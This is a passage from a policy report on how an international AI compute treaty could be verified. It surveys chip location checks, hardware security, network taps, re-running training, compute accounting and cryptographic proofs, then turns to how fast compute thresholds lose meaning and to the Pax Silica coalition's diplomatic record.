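Location checks, which time a chip's reply to a server, would reduce the number of visits. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A late reply proves little, since the network may just be busy, and even a prompt reply does not identify the building. The method also assumes that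 nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

Location verification is accurate enough for a supplier to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still in the region, which is roughly what the Chip Security Act would require of exporters. But it would not show a rival what the chip was computing.

### Security features in the chip

Baker and colleagues divide verification of a rule on training or use into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared ones. A cheat will look for the question the verifier is worst at answering. Suppose three independent methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a false training record, so that together they have an 87.5% chance. If the verifier has only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a well-informed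 cheat will build one instead of falsifying records. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself.

Security features in the AI chips could reveal more than any other layer of verification. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could sign a record of the code, data and model in each job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a test without showing each other their data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. A limited tool for signing records of AI work is already open source.

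The pilot shows that cooperative parties can use these features, but a treaty would need them to withstand a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect the current and next generations of AI chips to be too insecure for this use.

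### Network taps

Instead of relying on the AI chips themselves, the verifier could attach separate devices to them. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between servers, and inspectors would compare these samples with the declared work. Owners could add some taps to existing data centres, and both governments could examine the design. A tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyse the data immediately. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

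Interpreting the samples is harder. Nobody has a complete method for showing from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption would also hinder the analysis unless the owner disclosed some keys to protected devices.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious version of this idea. James Petrie and co-authors propose putting a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would count operations and monitor all instructions and data going in and out, and it could block forbidden work. Ansari notes that one secure processor is easier to protect than security circuits spread across a chip, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

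*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where the whole data centre connects to the outside world. Its design does not require both sides to trust the same processor, which would remove one of the main obstacles to verification between rivals. Inspectors would still need other tools to determine from the recording what the data centre had computed.

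### Re-running samples and adding up the compute

In a third technical layer, inspectors would re-run parts of the declared work and also use power meters and other sensors. During training, a developer saves the unfinished model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next, and check that the result is nearly the same. If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run with 1,000 intervals, that would take about 6% of the original compute.

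Researchers have tested a protocol like this and found defences against several kinds of false record. Baker and colleagues consider these tests limited and warn that the defences are rules of thumb that a new method of deception might defeat. Honest results can also differ slightly, because AI chips round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding.

Re-running declared work does not reveal a second, undeclared run on the same chips. For that, inspectors have to add up how much computing the cluster did:

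chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company declares one training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, that run would use about 3.5 million chip-hours, so the company has to account for the other half.

The weakness is the assumed 40% efficiency, because actual efficiency varies greatly with the work and the equipment. If the company honestly achieved only 36%, a tenth of the hours it spent would appear unexplained. Over a year, that would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on this cluster. An error of that size would be tolerable under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is 13 times the MIRI draft's limit. Better sensors could reduce the error, although precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip.

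### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The other three layers rely on people and are ready sooner. Large AI projects have many potential **whistleblowers**. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. Employees would need to know what their company had declared, since someone might recognise a false statement without knowing about the larger violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that visiting would not identify someone as a whistleblower. Financial rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

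**Interviews** might catch employees who do not intend to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and an AI agreement could limit the questions to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) includes such research as an option but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

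**National intelligence agencies** can monitor a country without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Smaller states would depend on what the large powers chose to share, but they could be somewhat reassured that the United States and China would each be eager to catch the other violating the agreement.

It is hard to say how well any of this would work against a small, loyal team under close surveillance. AI may also reduce the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing. Baker and colleagues mention requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. This would help only if the people running a secret project could not remove the behaviour.

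### Running only existing models

Plan A's pause would need a way to confirm that data centres only run existing models. A simple test is whether a cluster's activity looks like training. Ansari reports that, under cooperative conditions, classifiers using measurements such as power and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion. The classifiers also cannot show whether a cluster's work is allowed, because developers use finished models to write training data for new ones.

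Inspectors could get stronger evidence by choosing a random sample of answers and asking the same model the same questions again. Baker and colleagues find that the answers can be reproduced exactly if the operator records the random choices used to generate them and groups the requests in the same way, and both sides use consistent arithmetic. Companies would have to store some customers' questions, which creates a privacy problem, although storing them would cost only around 0.01% as much as answering them.

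Chips could also be restricted to running models on an approved list. Scher compares this to the digital locks on films and software, which have a poor record. If all these methods leave too much doubt, inspectors can have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort, because verifying that a site has no power is much easier than verifying what it is computing. Switching chips off works better for a halt than for a licensing agreement, whose members expect to keep making money from their data centres.

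### The price of cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory replace much of this inspection. The company would express its computation as a large set of equations and produce a short proof that it had solved them correctly. Anyone could check the proof within seconds without seeing the model or the data. But Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving an AI model's answers took about 500,000 times as much computing as generating them.

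That estimate is much too high. It compares 803 seconds to prove the work of a 13-billion-parameter model with an ordinary speed of 668 tokens (pieces of text) a second, and assumes that the 803 seconds covered one token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list the same result as covering 2,048 tokens. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the overhead to about 260. But this is too low, because the proof covered reading a prompt, which is faster than writing an answer. Reading 2,048 tokens takes roughly:

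2 × (13 × 10⁹) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations

The Nvidia A100 chip used for the proof could do that work in about 0.4 seconds at 40% of its peak speed, so the proof took around 2,000 times as long as the work. This ratio is much closer to Xia and colleagues' figure for fine-tuning, where proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

A thousandfold overhead still rules out proving every step of a large training run. Proving a run on 30,000 H100s in the time the run takes would need 30 million H100s, well above Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's stock. The fine-tuning proofs cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They are also for a kind of training that takes little compute and changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving a random sample of steps would take less compute than proving them all. If a run had 100,000 steps, proving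 100 of them at a thousandfold overhead would take about as much compute as the run.

Proofs that a finished model produced a given answer are improving faster. A commercial system called Attestable can prove 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, compared with about 2.5 a second in the earlier test on an A100. The two tests used different hardware and kinds of work, and Attestable handled one request at a time, while commercial services handle many. Even so, cryptographic checks of which model a data centre runs may become practical well before checks of how that model was trained.

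*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a narrower proof about training, in which a developer commits to a fixed model, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. Proving the main calculations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The system leaves out the steps that update a model during training, so it could support a rule about what a model can do but cannot show that a training run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP.

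### Limits on research

The MIRI draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and most of that research is harder to detect than a training run. Scher, who also worked on the draft, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, well within what the draft would let anyone own undeclared.

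Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so researchers need to test them in larger experiments, which are easier to notice. Inspectors who missed the original research could still look for undeclared methods by reviewing the code of every training run on the big monitored clusters. They could not stop a secret project from using its discoveries on its own hidden chips.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising against secret projects. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated reviews of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with human inspectors looking only at suspicious cases. The verifier could also station auditors in the most important laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

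The number of relevant researchers is probably in the tens of thousands, few enough for a determined government to monitor. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess also depends on people doing the research. If AI systems can do it, a secret project needs chips and a capable model but hardly any staff who might report it. A research ban would therefore be easier to verify if governments agreed on it before AI could do most AI research.

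These methods would be intrusive even if they worked. Software that monitors researchers' computers could help a government suppress legitimate science or political dissent. The shipment tracking required by a suppliers' club is much less intrusive.

### Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is partly an engineering problem, because an inspector needs an answer about the data more than the data itself. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and guard the machines, and the company would control what left the room. Code and models could go in, but only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", could come out.

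The size of that result limits how much it could leak. At one kilobyte a day, copying the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take over seven million years, but a kilobyte is enough to describe a useful new algorithm. Human inspectors who try one test after another could find more violations than a fixed program, but they would also learn and remember more. AI inspectors might eventually combine the adaptability of humans with the limited memory of a program, since the company could insist on erasing their memories after each visit. Both sides would first have to trust the AI.

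A rival could hide spying or sabotage equipment inside taps and sensors. To reduce this risk, both sides could agree on one simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. The devices could stay disconnected from the internet, with inspectors reading them on site while the owner's staff watched. Publishing the whole design would help both sides trust it but also help a cheater study it, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tests secret.

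Equipment that can switch off chips needs extra protection, since a hostile government could use it to cripple an economy. A treaty could require several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the owner's government could issue the licences that keep chips running, and the verifier could see every licence but not refuse any. Rivals would probably accept the second arrangement more readily, because it gives the verifier evidence without the power to shut down chips.

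None of these remedies hides where the data centres are. But rivals can accept this risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

### From designs to working equipment

The main surveys agree more about which tools exist than about which to rely on. MIRI's general survey of verification, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is the broadest and lists up to a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals and find that most focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Ansari is more cautious, finding that the tools a treaty most needs, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

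Their disagreement is largely about time. One design for an on-chip meter would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on a chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. H100s already have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of governance meters, and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years to get enough into use. If work began now, enough meters would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive two years before that if there were no deal.

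Money for this work has been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms the following year. They recommend pilot projects, then attacks by expert security teams, and only then mass production. Allies could run the pilots in their own data centres before any treaty with China, but Chinese experts would need to join the security tests early for China to trust the equipment.

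## Measurements: how fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

Even if inspectors could count every operation, a fixed compute limit would gradually weaken, because it caps the computing used in training, not the finished model's abilities. Developers can get a more capable model from the same compute by improving their algorithms and training data. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run at the limit or a hidden cluster that could exceed it. Better distributed training methods let a group split one run across several sites that each look harmless. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover.

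### What 10²⁴ FLOP would buy later

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a model that would originally have needed:

10²⁴ × *f*ᵗ FLOP

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *f* from 3 to 60. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to the MIRI draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

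| | *f* = 3 | *f* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit allows after one year, in original FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| What it allows after two years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Limit that would hold capability constant after two years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Unmonitored cluster that would be equally safe after two years | 1.8 chips | 0.004 chips |

At the low rate, developers would need just over four years to do with 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the common reporting threshold. At the high rate, they would need less than 14 months, and a treaty could be obsolete before legislatures ratified it.

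### Which rate to believe

The best-supported estimate is that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. This is the bottom of Barnett's range and close to the rate in the research Egan cites, which has the compute needed halving every eight months. But it is an average over past years, and the rate may depend on the size of the training run.

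For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI limit, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models.

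Measuring the price of using AI gives a much higher figure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's calculation that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of new capabilities falls fastest, about 75-fold a year, according to ifanr's Chinese summary of the study, *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026).

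This is the cost of running a model, so 13 is the wrong value for *f*. Part of the fall probably comes from small models that learned from the answers of much larger ones, and that part would slow if a treaty stopped the training of those larger models. Cheaper chips explain little of the fall. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks compute prices might even be rising.

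Progress in training seems to have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

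Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so that does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the curve should flatten again. That explanation fits the data from before 2026 well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart.

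But Anthropic has also sped up, which a catch-up at OpenAI would not explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

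Suppose, as a rough calculation, that compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, when *f* was 3. If total progress doubled while the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from algorithms would have tripled, and *f* would be 3³, or 27. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold increase, which includes other companies' models, *f* would be about 7. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that treaty drafters should not rely on the historical figure of 3. A gain inside one company takes time to reach others, so *f* is probably lower for a small group working in secret with published methods.

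### Compute spent after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A limit on pretraining alone would not cover reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft counts it, and separately limits further training of old models.

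Training limits don't count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, it may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch. That would help under the MIRI draft only if the inspectors also checked what finished models were doing.

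### How long a dangerous capability stays closed

For a non-proliferation pact, it matters how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 with the first public closed model to reach the same score. The open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

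Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which is more relevant to a pact than a general score. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every period by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

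If a closed model with a dangerous cyber skill came out in January, an open-weight model could, on these figures, match it by July or August. The governments would have about half a year to recognise the skill, agree on a test and stop the open-weight release, or only three months if the skill spread as fast as general ability. The 30 days of early access in the American voluntary scheme would add a month, which would still leave too little time to negotiate a new rule for each skill.

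The lag also limits what the pact can achieve. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Once a comparable model runs on such a chip, checks on cloud customers would do very little, because users would not need the cloud.

Lags in public releases probably understate how long a capability has existed, since laboratories may have had stronger models in private. A government with access to those models gets more warning.

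### A pause with a clock

A complete halt faces a related problem even if nobody publishes anything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. For 36 months, both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research and keep buying chips. Gan asks whether each country could respond in time if the other secretly resumed capabilities work.

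A follower that cheats advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption supplies 81% of its progress at first, but less as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

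Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. If the other country detects the cheating in time, the race resumes. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys a 32% chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to find the cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which that chance of detection costs more than the pause is worth.

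| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

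Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same model a leader that waited out the whole pause would still finish first.

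The result looks too optimistic for two other reasons. Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it may reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. And 32% is only enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The mechanism is still convincing, and Gan's assumption of fourfold growth a year seems reasonable, since it lies between Epoch AI's figures of 2.6 for raw compute and 4.6 for running agents. The growing stock of chips shortens the response time, so a pause would last longer if the parties also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft's council could do. Plan A's five-year pause would very probably need such a limit, or much cheaper monitoring.

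### How long governments can wait

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett of MIRI, covers the period before any agreement exists. It lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, from untracked chips to public dependence on AI services. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

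The argument is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once such a model exists, its owner cannot prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted, and inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. Nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so Barnett recommends that governments act now to preserve the option of restraint, while most AI compute is in fairly few large data centres.

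This is a strong case for chip registries and production records, which are useful under almost any agreement, but a weaker guide to when a halt should begin. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help build a catastrophic successor, yet the plan would let people keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not dangerous. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, some existing models may already meet the definition.

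### Lowering the limit, testing the model or restricting research

Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess *f*. If they planned for 3 and the true rate was 10, then after two years the limit would allow models that would originally have needed 11 times the intended compute. Planning for 10 when the true rate was 3 would make the limit 11 times lower than necessary. A technical body could adjust the limit as evidence came in, although developers would have an incentive to hide their best methods from it.

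As the limit falls, the size of cluster that people can own without inspection must also shrink. If *f* is 3, the MIRI draft's 16 chips would have to become one chip in about two and a half years, and if *f* is 60, in eight months. Licensing is affected much less if it aims to examine the leading models, since those will probably keep using far more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A halt has to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, so it must account for reductions in the compute needed to reach that level.

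**Capability triggers** don't require guessing *f* because they apply to the model itself. Their usual weakness is that a test may come too late or miss a capability. Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. Companies would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers can track the loss throughout training, and a better algorithm brings a model closer to the limit just as more compute does.

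Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but warned that a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into pieces. A treaty would need a common secret test set, inspectors to run it, and probably a separate limit on reinforcement learning. Loss would work better as a second trigger beside a FLOP limit than as a replacement for one.

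The remaining option is to **restrict research** so that *f* itself falls. Barnett thinks a halt needs some research restrictions to last more than a few months. A cap on training may itself lower *f* somewhat. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, but counts METR's failure to find any coming bottleneck as evidence against this.

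The slow progress in Patel and Han's small models is consistent with Davidson's suggestion, although Patel and Han used different methods from the studies that found threefold gains. Relying on that suggestion would be risky. Under a halt that covered only training, companies could still use thousands of copies of their existing models to work on better algorithms, so a research ban would have to cover research by those models as well as by people.

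## The diplomatic record: Pax Silica and the US-China talks

No government has yet signed an agreement to limit training compute, AI research or the release of models. The United States has pursued more modest agreements. It has built Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chains behind AI, with allies and other partners. It has also reached a few understandings with China about nuclear weapons, terrorists, AI incidents and military decisions. Pax Silica includes many of the countries that a plurilateral compute agreement would need, and the talks with China touch on some of the subjects of a narrow non-proliferation pact.

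### The founding text

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Their *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words and is not binding. The signatories mostly "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Their strongest commitments are that they "intend" to strengthen security cooperation and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They did not create a secretariat or set any deadlines.

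The text mentions computing power, semiconductors and frontier models as things the members want to build together. No member promises to license training runs or to tell the others about them.

The offer of access is the part of Pax Silica most relevant to a compute agreement. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country would qualify for advanced chips by regulating its AI developers. Pax Silica offers "trusted partners" access without defining them, and the surrounding sentences are about fair market practices and reliable supply, so a country could presumably qualify without regulating AI at all. The coalition therefore offers the reward Belfield wants to use, but without a safety condition.

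On export controls, the founders went no further than recognising the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. Each government keeps its own control list and makes its own licensing decisions, without even a no-undercut rule like that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Twenty-five signatories

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth countries to sign, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, which called this a significant milestone. India signed in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, people were at first unsure what the grouping was for. Indian media focused on semiconductors, while the American ambassador described a wider supply chain that included minerals, energy and manufacturing. Others saw a club whose members could enforce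 chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

Ten more countries signed in the last week of June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

New members joined for their own reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Shortly before signing, the Commission had proposed a second Chips Act to strengthen the EU's own semiconductor supply. The Emirates already had a bilateral AI partnership with Washington, which Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, praised around the June meeting, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).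 Europe wants to depend less on foreign chips, while the Emirates want to import more of them. Both aims fit a declaration about secure supply, but they would probably conflict in a negotiation over how much compute each party may have.

The June meeting also produced a second text, which makes a licensing agreement seem less likely. MLex describes it as a commitment to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. ITIF calls it the AI Opportunity Statement and counts 35 signatories, ten more than the supply-chain declaration. It is no more binding than the declaration, so a government could still introduce licences for large training runs. But it would have to explain the change to its partners, above all the United States, which wrote the programme and controls most of the chips.

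### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a longer document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some reports count nine because they leave out the United States. The list had apparently not grown by early December, when Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) named the same ten.

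The seven founders, Qatar, the Emirates and India signed the more detailed text. They make up fewer than half of the coalition's members, and the EU did not sign. Of the five countries whose participation Belfield considers essential to a chip agreement, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. Without TSMC's factories or ASML's lithography machines, the signatories could not control the supply of advanced chips by themselves, although American law reaches both companies in other ways.

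Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's announcement, gives the fullest account of the declaration's contents. The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying critical infrastructure and sensitive technology that need protection. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. Sensitive technology covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could bring significant military or intelligence advantages, give someone undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security.

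That definition covers chips, chipmaking tools and probably AI model weights. It might even cover published weights, because a hostile actor can acquire them by download. But the definition is about advantage to a hostile state or group, so it would not obviously cover a model that was dangerous because its developer could not control it. A compute agreement motivated by the risk of losing control would need a different definition.

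The rule on unauthorised transfer also depends on national law, because the signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology. If a trader in a member country sold servers to a Chinese buyer, and the trader's own country allowed the sale, the United States might regard the transfer as illicit, but the trader's government would have no policy to enforce. A common control list would solve this problem, and the shared framework could be a first step towards one.

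The signatories proposed five working groups:

- **Pro-innovation policy** would deal with the rules that governments set for AI.
- **Adoption** would promote the use of AI in important parts of the economy.
- **Supply-chain cooperation** would cover every level of the technology, from raw materials to finished systems.
- **Safe harbours and security hubs** would develop protected places for the supply chain.
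- **Security and resilience** would deal with threats to AI systems and the technology behind them.

The security and resilience group is the natural place to discuss stolen model weights and smuggled chips. The supply-chain group could agree on common records of who makes and buys chips. The policy group would probably push against such measures, since its title describes regulation mainly as a possible obstacle to innovation. The table compares the coalition's position after San Francisco with the main parts of a plurilateral compute agreement.

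| Part of a compute agreement | Pax Silica in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Participation by the main chip suppliers | Three of Belfield's five signed in San Francisco |
| A common control list | A shared framework for identifying sensitive technology |
| Limits or licences for large training runs | None |
| Chip tracking | A proposed cargo-checking pilot in Panama |
| Inspection of data centres | None |
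| Duties that bind members | None |
| Denial of chips to non-parties | Left to each member's export controls |

### The fund and the Panama pilot

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times points out that announcing an intention does not appropriate the money, and it could not establish how much the government had committed or spent. The full $250 million would be less than 4% of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer had cost by March 2025. The department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add more.

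The most interesting project for a compute agreement is the "Silicon Highway", an AI-assisted system for checking cargo that would begin in Panama. It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically, and let qualifying cargo through faster, so customs officers could focus their inspections on suspicious shipments. The State Department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August. It offered up to $50 million for the pilot and its possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing gives the estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the award.

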